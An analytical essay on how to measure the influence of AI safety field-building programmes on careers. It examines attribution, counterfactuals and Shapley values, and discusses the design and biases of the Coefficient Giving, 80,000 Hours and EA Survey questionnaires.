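# Measuring how AI safety field-building influences careers and ideas

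## What field-building influence is and why it is hard to trace

People in AI safety try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, aims to increase the number, skill or influence of those people. Field-builders find people who could run experiments on AI models or draft policies, and teach, advise or persuade them, but may never do that work themselves.

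Field-building takes many forms. Courses introduce beginners to the arguments and the research. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people since it started in 2021. Fellowships give smaller groups closer training, often under a mentor. MATS, for instance, pairs people entering AI safety with established researchers. Student groups hold reading groups and retreats at universities, and conferences and workshops let newcomers meet people already working in the field. Careers advisers talk individuals through their options. Books, blogs and podcasts are often how people first encounter the subject. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that is itself a field-builder, also lists shared offices and grantmaking. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety work (known as Open Philanthropy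 until 2025), gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya Bergal (2026), who works on the team.

The AI safety field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, which attributes much of the growth to field-building and some to the public interest that followed advanced language models. That may well be right, but we can't tell from headcounts how much each contributed, because field-building programmes and public interest grew over the same years and probably reinforced each other.

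This is a problem of attribution, which means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to a particular cause. Attribution is hard here because much of the influence is diffuse, meaning that it spreads over many people, years or intermediate steps, and no single record shows its cause. Marius Hobbhahn's career, one of the histories that Bergal collected, is an example. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then went into machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him do safety research on the side. In early 2023 he paused his PhD and joined MATS. He came to think that deceptive alignment (roughly, an AI system behaving well while it hides other aims) was the biggest problem and that nobody was building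 tests for it, and he founded Apollo Research.

The book, the grant and the fellowship could each be credited with helping to bring about Apollo Research. MATS and the fund have records of him, but whoever gave him the book probably kept no list of recipients. Bergal also chose her subjects because she thinks highly of their work, so the histories show how many influences can go into one career, but not how often the same book or grant had no effect.

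### Four effects behind one placement figure

Training programmes often report the share of their alumni who now work in AI safety. At least four effects can contribute to that share.

A programme may cause someone to enter the field who otherwise never would have. Most readers will interpret placement figures this way. This effect is the largest per person because it includes every year that the person goes on to work in the field.

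Or it may accelerate an entry that was coming anyway, changing when someone enters the field but not whether they do. One person Bergal quotes had both a career grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship in AI governance, and thinks they would probably have reached governance work without them, but much more slowly. Acceleration is hard to measure because its apparent size depends on when it is measured. Suppose a fellowship brings a person's entry forward by two years, and her otherwise identical twin misses the fellowship. After one year, she has a job in the field and her twin does not, so the programme seems to have produced a whole career. After three years, both have jobs and the programme seems to have had no effect. The true gain is two years of work, plus whatever those two years led to.

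A third possibility is that the person would have taken the same job at the same time anyway, but does it better because of field-building. Job titles don't show this improvement, and neither do placement figures, which count everyone equally. It could still matter more than headcount if 80,000 Hours is right that the best people in the field are considerably more productive than their peers.

Field-building can also change what people believe or choose to study. Another of Bergal's subjects, who went on to make videos for 80,000 Hours, attended a 2022 workshop on AI risk. He left persuaded that the problem was important and less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to address it. A count of placements would eventually include his job but miss his change of mind. Changes like this can also spread through papers and conversations to people who never attended an event and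 whom no programme has on record.

All four effects can also be negative. 80,000 Hours lists some ways this can happen: steering people towards work less useful than what they would otherwise have done, giving them advice that doesn't suit them, or putting off capable people with a poor first impression. It thinks these outcomes are much rarer than the good ones, but says that people who never get involved are hard to survey. A placement figure counts only the people recruited, so a programme that recruited ten people and put off twenty would still report ten.

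### The counterfactual and its two parts

To say that a programme, text or person had an effect is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a particular career, so evaluators have to estimate it or, often, assume it.

80,000 Hours' estimate of BlueDot's influence depends heavily on how much it assumes the courses changed people's chances of joining the field. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours argues that even if the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join the field, that amounts to nearly 100 careers. Unlike the count of people, the 10% is a supposition, which 80,000 Hours plainly means as a cautious one. If we round the count to 1,000 and read "10% more likely" as multiplying each person's chances by 1.1, about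 909 would have joined anyway and 91 would not. Assuming 1% instead gives about 10 careers, and assuming 50% gives about 333.

Even a correct figure there would answer only half the question. A placement has two counterfactuals inside it:

- Would this person have got there anyway?
- Would the post have gone to someone equally good?

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a programme reports 100 alumni in AI safety jobs. Sixty of them would have got those jobs without it, which leaves 40. For 30 of those 40 jobs, the employer had a runner-up who would have done just as well. That leaves 10 jobs where the work is better because the programme existed.

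Ten may be too low, because it leaves out what the 30 runners-up did instead. If they took other AI safety jobs that would have stayed empty, the field still gained 30 people, but not if they left for other industries. So the answer depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs, which seems to vary by type of job. 80,000 Hours reports that some openings draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants, with a significant gap between the best candidate and the second best. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and also described hiring as extremely selective, adding that this keeps promising candidates out. Both organisations supply talent, so their reports call for some caution. But one example in the 80,000 Hours guide is hard to explain away. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for a single round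 of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run it at the same time. The runner-up for a place on the fellowship was therefore probably almost as good as the person chosen, but the runner-up for the job of helping to run it apparently was not.

### Dividing credit among several influences

Even an evaluator who knew every counterfactual would have trouble assigning credit, because most careers have several influences and the obvious rule for dividing credit among them fails.

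The obvious rule for assigning credit, which lawyers call the but-for test, can give out more than 100% of the credit for a single outcome. Under this rule, an influence gets credit for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose a student hears about a fellowship through her university's AI safety group, completes the fellowship and gets a job. Without the group she would never have heard of the fellowship, and without the fellowship nobody would have hired her. The test therefore gives the group and the fellowship 100% of the credit each, for a total of 200%.

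A student might read a book and take an online course in the same month, when either would have been enough to bring him into the field. Removing just one would not have changed the outcome, so each gets zero credit on this accounting, even though his career plainly had causes. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the best-known legal version, in which two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Under the but-for test, neither person counts as a cause, because either fire would have been enough. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point with Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus and so would get no credit for it under this test.

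Double counting can lead donors to choose worse projects, as well as inflate the impact reported in annual reports. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. If they fund the joint project, each can truthfully say that those 15 units would not exist without their gift. Donors who want the largest but-for figure will therefore choose the joint project, which produces 15 units in total, although the separate projects would have produced 20.

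Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine the influences arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Note what each adds at the moment it arrives, then take the average. For two influences, A and B, write *v* for the result that a given set of them would produce. A's share is then

½ × *v*(A alone) + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B alone)].

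For the student who needed both the group and the fellowship, *v* is 0 for either alone and 1 for the two together, so each share is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0), or 50%. For the student with the book and the course, *v* is 1 for either alone and 1 for both, so each share is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 1), or 50%. In both cases the shares add up to 100%. The bracket on the right of the formula is the but-for test. According to Ferey and Dehez, the test fails because it measures only what an influence adds when all the others are already in place.

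The shares are equal only when the influences are interchangeable. Suppose a student needed a fellowship and encouragement from either of two friends to apply. The fellowship's share is then two-thirds and each friend's is one-sixth, the same split that Ferey and Dehez derive for three firms polluting a fish pond. The method can also account for who else could have had the job. In Sempere's hiring example, an organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The but-for credit of any one applicant is zero. The Shapley value is 75 for the organisation, which created the post, and about 8.3 for each applicant. A programme that trained one of the applicants can claim at most part of that applicant's 8.3.

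The but-for test measures what would be lost if one thing disappeared and everything else stayed. A funder deciding whether to close a programme needs to know this, and the Shapley value can mislead them. Closing the fellowship that the student could not do without would lose her whole career, although its Shapley share is half. The online course also has a share of half, but closing it would lose nothing while the book stayed in print. The Shapley value divides a known total fairly, which suits prizes, payments and adding up the claims of many programmes without counting the same person five times. The donors could also avoid their mistake more simply by comparing the two plans as joint plans, 15 units against 20.

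The Shapley value doesn't get rid of the counterfactual problem either. Calculating it requires a value for every combination of influences, and four influences have 15 combinations. Only the combination of all four actually happened, so the values for the other 14 are guesses.

### What can be seen and what must be inferred

Every method for measuring field-building's influence combines recorded data with an inference about what would have happened otherwise. Coefficient Giving has surveyed people in the field about what drew them in, but their answers rely on memory. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 alumni profiles. Such profiles can show where people went after a fellowship, but not where they would have gone without it. Comparison groups come closer to showing that, but none of the 17 training programmes in a 2026 audit had published one.

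| Kind of evidence | What is observed | What must be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of people in the field | The influences that respondents name | That those influences changed their careers, and that people outside the survey would answer similarly |
| Records of programme alumni | Where former participants work, and from when | That the programme got them there |
| Counterfactual questions and interviews | What people believe they would have done otherwise | What they would in fact have done |
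| Experiments on self-knowledge | Whether people notice an influence that the experimenter controls | That they judge influences on their careers about as well, or as badly |
| Comparison groups | Outcomes for participants and for similar people who did not take part | That taking part was the only difference that mattered |
| Records of how ideas spread | Who cited or repeated an idea, and when | That they got it from that source and would not have reached it alone |
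| Long follow-ups | Outcomes years after contact with a programme | How much is due to that contact and how much to everything since |

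## Asking people in the field what drew them in

The most direct way to find out what brings people into a field is to ask those already in it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, did this in 2020 and 2023. Its staff wanted to know which programmes, writings and people had helped, so they could make better grants. 80,000 Hours still cites the 2023 results as evidence that field-building works.

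Both surveys covered more than AI safety. The 2020 respondents did, or hoped to do, longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. That mostly meant reducing risks from AI or pandemics, or recruiting others to do so. The 2023 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks in general, or seemed likely to. The published rankings don't separate respondents in AI safety from the others.

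### The people who took the 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy ran its first survey, which was invitation-only, between September and November 2020. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building suggested people whose careers looked unusually valuable. As a rough test, the team asked advisers whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop magic from permanently barring the person from the field. The team also wanted people it had come to rate highly since mid-2017, so that their answers would reflect fairly recent programmes. Some advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about.

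The team invited 242 people and 217 (90%) answered, a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours (the team had told people two), although the $200 that respondents could keep or give to charity may have helped. With only 25 people missing, non-response can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger worry. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data come mainly from success stories and include very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away.

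The respondents were also unusual in other ways. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. They were also deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They reported more involvement than people who answered an identically worded question in the movement's own survey that year. Many were young, and a large group had no clear career plan yet.

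### Four ways to score the answers

The survey began with open questions. Respondents wrote a short account of how they had come to this work, then listed anything that had raised the amount of good they expected to do. They compared themselves with siblings or classmates of similar ability and background, so they were to leave out going to university if most of their peers had gone too. The instructions were to look beyond effective altruism, and separate prompts covered their teenage years, their life since then and the people who had mattered to them. They then picked from their answers the four factors that had helped most.

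Respondents saw a list of 34 "influences" only later. These were organisations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. Respondents rated how much each one had helped or hindered them and, separately, how they felt about it. They then named the three that had helped most.

The team turned these answers into four measures.

The top factors measure comes from the open question. It is the number of times people picked an item as one of their four, divided by the total of 867 picks. An organisation that 20 people picked would score about 2.3%. The team used some judgement in counting. It gave half a pick to each book when one answer combined two, and it split credit for careers coaching from 80,000 Hours equally between the organisation and the coach.

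Free-text mentions also come from the open questions, but they include every item a respondent brought up, even if it did not make the final four. An item's score is the percentage of respondents who mentioned it, so a blog that someone once enjoyed counts as much as a mentor who changed her career.

Impact points come from the ratings of the 34 listed influences. The team gave each rating a value:

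| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot | +10 |
| Helped | +3 |
| Slightly helped | +1 |
| Neutral, or no significant interaction | 0 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings at most three times, which stopped generous people from giving every influence ten points. They could also tick more than one rating for the same influence, and the team averaged them. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point, the same as someone who ticked only "slightly helped", so the totals don't show which respondents had mixed feelings. An influence's score is its total points divided by the total for all influences.

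The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points is a judgement, and it can change which influence ranks highest. Suppose five people say a workshop helped them a lot, while 30 say a blog helped them slightly and another five say the blog helped them. The workshop gets 50 points and the blog gets 30 + 15 = 45. If the three ratings were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead, the workshop would get 15 and the blog 40.

The last measure, top influences, uses the three items that respondents named just after reading a list of 34 candidates. It otherwise works like top factors. Respondents could write in other items, but write-ins made up only 6% of the answers.

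| Measure | Had respondents seen the list? | Do small effects count? | Do harms count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | No | No |
| Free-text mentions | No | Yes, as much as large ones | No |
| Impact points | Yes | Yes, for fewer points | Yes |
| Top influences | Yes | No | No |

Respondents were also told in the questionnaire that they would be asked whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given factor had been missing. None of the four measures uses those answers, so a book that a student would have found a month later anyway can score as highly as one she would otherwise never have found.

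### Secret weights for people's careers

The team calculated each measure twice, once counting every respondent equally and once weighting each respondent's answers by the estimated value of their career to the world. If one person with a weight of 100 said that a fellowship had helped a lot, the fellowship received 1,000 weighted points, the same as if 20 people with a weight of 5 each had said so.

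One adviser set the initial weights by reading brief career details and comments for all 217 people and giving each person a number, often without knowing them. Other advisers gave their own numbers where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. Most people got a weight below 100, and a few got weights far above 100. Six people who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it all got the same weight, because ranking them would have been awkward. Only the project's staff and a few advisers had access to the weights.

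Weighting people makes sense because a funder that cares about how much good people do, and not only how many it recruits, should care whether a programme helped the most productive ones. But the weights are guesses about the future, and nobody outside the project can check them. The team said that less than a year later it would have given some people quite different weights.

Weighting also builds the advisers' opinions into the rankings. OpenAI scored much better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. If the advisers gave those employees high weights partly because they worked at OpenAI, then its high position partly reflects what the advisers already believed. The survey also recorded opinions of OpenAI before a group of its employees left to form Anthropic.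 People with more years in the work tended to get higher weights, which favors whatever was around when they started.

For most items, the weights did not affect the results much, because influences that helped many people had usually also helped the people with high weights. The team reran the analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, who were mostly the people it knew least about, and the main results barely changed.

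### Where the credit went

Organisations received about 60–70% of the credit given to the 34 influences, written works 20–30%, and groups and other places for discussion 10–20%, depending on the scoring method. These shares also depend on which influences the team listed. If it had listed more books and fewer organisations, books would probably have received more of the credit.

The open question also allowed respondents to credit individual people, such as a friend or a mentor. Among the answers that the team could categorise, organisations received about 40%, individual people 30%, written works 15% and groups 10%. But only 38% of the 867 picks fell into any of these categories, so organisations received about 15% of all picks. Most of the uncategorised picks were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament, or broad answers such as "the EA community". A field-builder could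 therefore truthfully report that organisations got 65%, 40% or 15% of the credit, depending on which alternatives were included.

Rose lists the influences that did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly because of its EA Global and EAGx conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford
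- the writings of Nick Bostrom, of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and of the moral philosopher Peter Singer.

OpenAI, the online forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran reasoning workshops, did as well on some measures but much worse on others.

Three writers did about as well as whole organisations. When respondents answered without seeing the list, they didn't name any major influence from the movement that the team had overlooked. The closest was the blog Wait But Why, which mattered to only a few people. The open questions made this check possible, because people can hardly show that a list is incomplete if they only rate what is on it.

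Before the survey, the team thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts were over 100 times more influential than the rest. The results looked more even, with the best influences scoring about 40 times as many impact points as the worst. Every influence got some points, and none got more than 10% of the total.

That is some evidence that many different efforts help, but the scoring probably made their effects look more equal than they were. Suppose a fellowship changed the course of someone's career and a podcast gave her one useful idea. She might think the fellowship mattered a thousand times more, but the most she could give it was 10 points to the podcast's 1. The gap could be bigger in the overall results only if some influences reached more people than others, or reached people with higher weights. The other three measures also understate the differences, since a mention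 or a pick counts the same however large the effect behind it.

The results were not adjusted for size or cost either. An influence with 40 times the points of another might have cost 400 times as much, in which case the other earned ten times as many points per dollar. A funder choosing its next grant would want this comparison, which the published results don't include.

Reported harms were rare, with less than 10% of the points negative for all but a few influences. The ten items connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning, tended to attract more negative reactions than the others, although several still had a large positive total. But like placement figures, these results leave out anyone whom an influence drove away completely.

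The section on groups in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that respondents mentioned 66 groups. University groups received 64% of the points that went to groups, or 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% after weighting. Those four had been running for much longer than some of the others and so had had more time to influence people, which means their larger share doesn't show that a new group at another top university would do worse.

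A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said this was an important part of how the group affected them, for instance because organising it drew them further into the ideas. That is a real effect of having a group, but it is different from the effect on someone who attends a few meetings. Someone keen enough to start a group may also have been likely to go into the field anyway.

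Of the 155 respondents who had been involved with a group, the analysts also adjusted eight people's ratings of it to fit the rest of what they had written. In one case they lowered "helped" to "slightly helped" because the group hardly featured in the person's story. This seems reasonable, and eight cases won't have changed much, but it does mean the analysts didn't always take a person's rating at face value.

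### How the rankings changed with the question

The two measures based on open questions and the two based on the list gave noticeably different rankings. Open Philanthropy itself differed the most, ranking 1st or 2nd when respondents had seen the list and 13th or 15th when they had not. In the weighted results, local and student groups showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or tied for first on the open questions but 4th or 7th with the list.

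Individual respondents were inconsistent too. The team looked closely at 50 of them and found that about 20% had picked an organisation, written work or discussion platform among their top four factors, but later left it out in favour of one they hadn't picked before. Those answers can't both be accurate. Suppose someone says a student group was one of the four things that helped her most in her whole life, and doesn't pick 80,000 Hours. When she then chooses the three most helpful items from the list, she shouldn't pick 80,000 Hours and leave out the student group.

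One reason to trust the open questions more is that a list is a little like a leading question. People asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of things that did help them and that they had forgotten. Both could be happening, and the team said it didn't know whether open questions or lists gave more accurate answers overall.

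I would trust the open answers more than the list for Open Philanthropy's own ranking. Respondents knew it was running the survey, and it could see who had said what. It also funded many of the organisations on the list, so some people may have given it credit for what its grantees did. The team said readers should mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high ranking from the list for the same two reasons.

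Other differences are harder to explain, because the two kinds of question differed in more than the presence of a list. The open questions asked about a whole life, including parents and personality, while the list covered 34 items, and everyone answered the open questions first. The team could have isolated the list's effect by showing it to a random half of respondents before the open questions, then comparing the two halves' answers to those questions. Even then, all respondents would have known that the survey was about effective altruism and related ideas, which probably brought these to mind from the start.

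Small numbers also make the rankings less stable. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute came 3rd, 4th and 5th on the unweighted top factors measure, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents picked each one, so a few people answering differently could have changed the order.

The team recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. This reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects two of the four. Open Philanthropy ranked 1st, 2nd, 13th and 15th, which averages to about 8th, although no measure ranked it near there. It is safer to look for influences that did well on all four measures. 80,000 Hours and the student groups did, so we can be fairly confident that these respondents thought they were important. We should be much less confident about whether one was more important than the other.

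Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each measure, rounded, because it worried that people would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly. That is understandable given how much the rankings depended on the method, but it limits further analysis by outsiders, who can't test how the results would change under a different points scale.

### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's second survey had a similar design. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports results from 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The published figures come from an open question that asked for the four most important influences on their current career path. An open question is less likely to lead respondents towards particular answers.

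Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table shows some of the individual answers, which the team sorted into categories by hand.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
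| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Most of the names near the top belong to effective altruism rather than AI safety specifically. Bergal says that before 2023 far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than directly, and that this has since changed. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so the low figure for MATS is poor evidence of its influence now.

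Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. People found through these organisations are more likely than others to have benefited from one. Hypothetically, if 100 of the 329 respondents had come from those organisations and 80% of them had named a funded programme, the figure for everyone else would be about 51%, compared with the overall 60%.

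The other weakness is sponsor priming. Because Coefficient Giving ran the survey, respondents may have been more likely to think of things it funded. An open-ended question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but gives no corrected figure.

### What the 60% figure means

The programmes the team funds could deserve much less than 60% of the credit. Sixty percent of the 329 respondents is about 197 people, and with four answers each, all 329 could give 1,316 answers. If each of the 197 had named one funded programme and three other things, funded programmes would have received 197 of the 1,316 answers, or 15%. The share would reach 60% only if all 197 had used all four answers on funded programmes. The actual share is somewhere in between, and probably much closer to 15%, since respondents also gave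 answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

The figure also depends on how widely the team spreads its money. If the team began funding a popular organisation the day before the survey, everyone who named that organisation would count towards the total, even though the funding played no part in influencing them. A funder that supports most of the well-known programmes in a field will get a high figure regardless of how much difference its grants made.

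The 60% is some evidence that field-building programmes influence careers, though it doesn't measure the effect of Coefficient Giving's grants. Respondents could have named anything, and most named something that field-builders had deliberately set up. It is hard to see how sponsor priming and a skewed sample alone could have produced such a number if these programmes hardly ever played a noticeable part in people's careers.

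The figure becomes less precise when other people repeat it. In its guide to AI safety careers, 80,000 Hours writes that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people "in the field" and that "over 60%" named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks more generally, or only seemed likely to, but readers of the guide will naturally take "the field" to mean AI safety. The guide doesn't mention the survey's date (2023), how the team found its respondents, or the possibility of sponsor priming. Its footnote directs readers to the career stories that Coefficient Giving collected, not to the survey results.

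Two other changes are harder to judge. Bergal gives 60%, not "over 60%", and counts only programmes and organisations that the team was funding. Including field-building projects that it wasn't funding could only raise the share or leave it unchanged, so "over 60%" may well be true of field-building as a whole. Bergal also commented on a draft of the guide and might have known an unpublished figure. But the published figure shows only that, in 2023, 60% of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named something that Coefficient Giving's team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers.

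## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

Coefficient Giving surveyed people whom its staff, advisers or contacts thought promising. Other surveys cover the users of a particular organisation, or are open to anyone in a community. The list or group from which researchers draw respondents is called the sampling frame. 80,000 Hours features in surveys of all three kinds, so comparing its results across them shows how much the sampling frame can affect the results.

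| Survey | Who could answer | What it asked | Share naming 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | People working on catastrophic risks, or likely to | The four biggest influences on your career path, with no list | 20% |
| 80,000 Hours user survey, 2022 | Anyone who had used 80,000 Hours | The most influential resource connected with effective altruism | 61% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Anyone in the effective altruism community | Everything that was important in getting you involved, from a list | 59% |

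The top-four question produced a figure a third as high as the question about the single biggest influence, though it would normally produce a higher one because it gives four chances to be named. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Coefficient Giving's question wasn't limited to effective altruism. The groups were also very different, and the 61% comes from people who had all used 80,000 Hours.

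### Asking an organisation's own users

The invitation to the 2022 survey went to anyone who had ever interacted with 80,000 Hours, even by reading one article or hearing one podcast episode. The survey took about 20 minutes and every question was optional. In their responses, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact, so at least that many took part.

One question asked which organisations, people or books had "also" influenced respondents' careers or career plans, which assumes that 80,000 Hours had influenced them. Respondents could tick several answers, and 59% ticked the Centre for Effective Altruism. But when 80,000 Hours reported which resource had been most influential, the Centre got 7% and 80,000 Hours got 61%. Both organisations could therefore truthfully say they had influenced about 60% of these people, but the Centre's figure counts any influence, while 80,000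 Hours' figure counts only people it influenced most.

The way 80,000 Hours found respondents also favoured people it had helped. It promoted the survey three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast, and put banners on its website. It emailed everyone it had advised, and people on an internal list of those who said it had helped them get a specific job. Team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. It also contacted some applicants it had turned down for advising, and people who had given it negative feedback, which would have reduced the bias a little.

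The survey is a sensible way to find people whose careers 80,000 Hours has changed, but a poor way to estimate how common they are. 80,000 Hours reports that its newsletter had 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022. Even if 3,000 people answered the survey, that would equal only about 1% of the subscribers. People who owed their job to 80,000 Hours were also probably much keener to spend 20 minutes on the survey than people who had skimmed an article.

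The number of people who report an effect is more reliable than the percentage. In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users whether it had caused them to significantly change their career plans, and told them to be "brutally honest". Sixty-six people said yes and 139 said no, so 32% reported a change. If another 1,000 users had answered and all said no, the share would have dropped to about 5%, but 66 people would still have said yes. Those 66 could be wrong about the cause, but their number doesn't depend on how many unaffected users ignored the survey.

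### Letting anyone answer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which is open to the whole effective altruism community. 3,567 people took part in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024. Many of them don't work on AI, so the results are at best indirect evidence about AI safety. The survey asks people to tick all the factors on a list that were important for getting them involved in effective altruism. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 58.0% ticked 80,000 Hours and 44.0% ticked personal contact with people in the movement.

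80,000 Hours cites the similar 2024 result of 59% as evidence that it remains one of the main ways into the community. It also cites the 34% who said it was among the largest influences on their ability to do good, although that question covered only the previous 12 months.

An open survey reaches only people who hear about it. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through the blog Astral Codex Ten. When the analysts excluded respondents who came through 80,000 Hours, the share who said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%, which implies a share of roughly 86% among those excluded. When they excluded respondents who came through Astral Codex Ten, the share who said the blog was important fell more steeply, from 25.4% to 16.8%.

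The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Some people came to the survey through 80,000 Hours because it had brought them into the movement, so leaving them out removes real cases of its influence along with the excess. The broad finding still holds without them, since more than half of the other respondents also ticked 80,000 Hours.

The 2024 results also show what happens when the question stays the same and only the respondents change. The analysts split people by how involved they were in effective altruism:

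| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| A local or student group | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| GiveWell, which recommends charities | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| EA Global conferences | 24.9% | 3.3% |

A funder that asked only the highly engaged people would conclude that personal contact mattered about twice as much as GiveWell, while one that asked only the others would conclude that GiveWell mattered much more. Both conclusions could be accurate for the people asked. However, some of the differences are partly due to how the survey defines engagement, because it gives attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement.

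The results also depend on when respondents joined. In 2014, 39.1% of EA Survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. A survey of mostly early joiners would therefore greatly overstate LessWrong's importance to people joining now.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

AI safety researchers are hard to sample, which makes it difficult to survey them separately from everyone else in effective altruism. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, offering to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. The questions covered personality, moral values and opinions about research, and AE Studio didn't report what had drawn people into the field. But readers' arguments about who had answered apply to any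 survey that recruits this way.

One reader started AE Studio's survey but gave up because it was too long. This reader guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time, and that an unfamiliar company would have put many others off. AE Studio replied that about 80% of its respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents named OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many others as employers, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

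AE Studio's figures make it unlikely that most of the sample were beginners, but they don't show that the sample was representative. The list of employers included any organisation where even one respondent worked, and someone with only 13 months in the field would count as having more than a year's experience. To check whether the sample was representative, AE Studio would have needed a reasonably complete list of alignment researchers to compare it with, which it didn't have.

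Surveys can also target the people who run the field. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports what people running top AI safety organisations said about their hiring needs and how applicants could improve their skills. Several programmes came up more than once. The answers are useful evidence of which programmes employers respect, but little evidence of what brought people into the field, since an employer can recommend a programme that none of its staff attended.

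### Why a sample of entrants can't show an effect

Even a perfect sample of people in AI safety would include only those who had entered the field, a problem known as selection on the outcome. To find out whether something made entry more likely, we also need to know how common it was among people who didn't enter.

Suppose that 100 people from a group of 1,000 similar students go into AI safety, and 25 of the 100 had attended an AI safety student group. A survey of the entrants would show that a quarter of them had attended, which sounds like a success for the group. But whether attendance went along with a higher chance of entering depends on the 900 people whom the survey leaves out:

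| Non-entrants who had attended | Attenders who entered | Non-attenders who entered |
|---|---|---|
| 225 of 900 | 25 of 250 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| 45 of 900 | 25 of 70 (36%) | 75 of 930 (8%) |
| 450 of 900 | 25 of 475 (5%) | 75 of 525 (14%) |

In the first row, attendance doesn't predict entry, because 10% of students enter whether or not they attended. In the second, attenders are more than four times as likely to enter as non-attenders, and in the third they are much less likely to. The survey of entrants would give the same results in all three cases.

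Even the second row doesn't prove that the group had an effect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 students were already keen on AI safety, and that half of these keen students enter the field whether or not they attend, while none of the other students enter. If 50 of the 70 attenders were keen, 25 attenders would enter. The 930 non-attenders would include the other 150 keen students, 75 of whom would enter. These are the numbers in the second row, but in this example the group changed nobody's career and only attracted people who were more likely to enter anyway.

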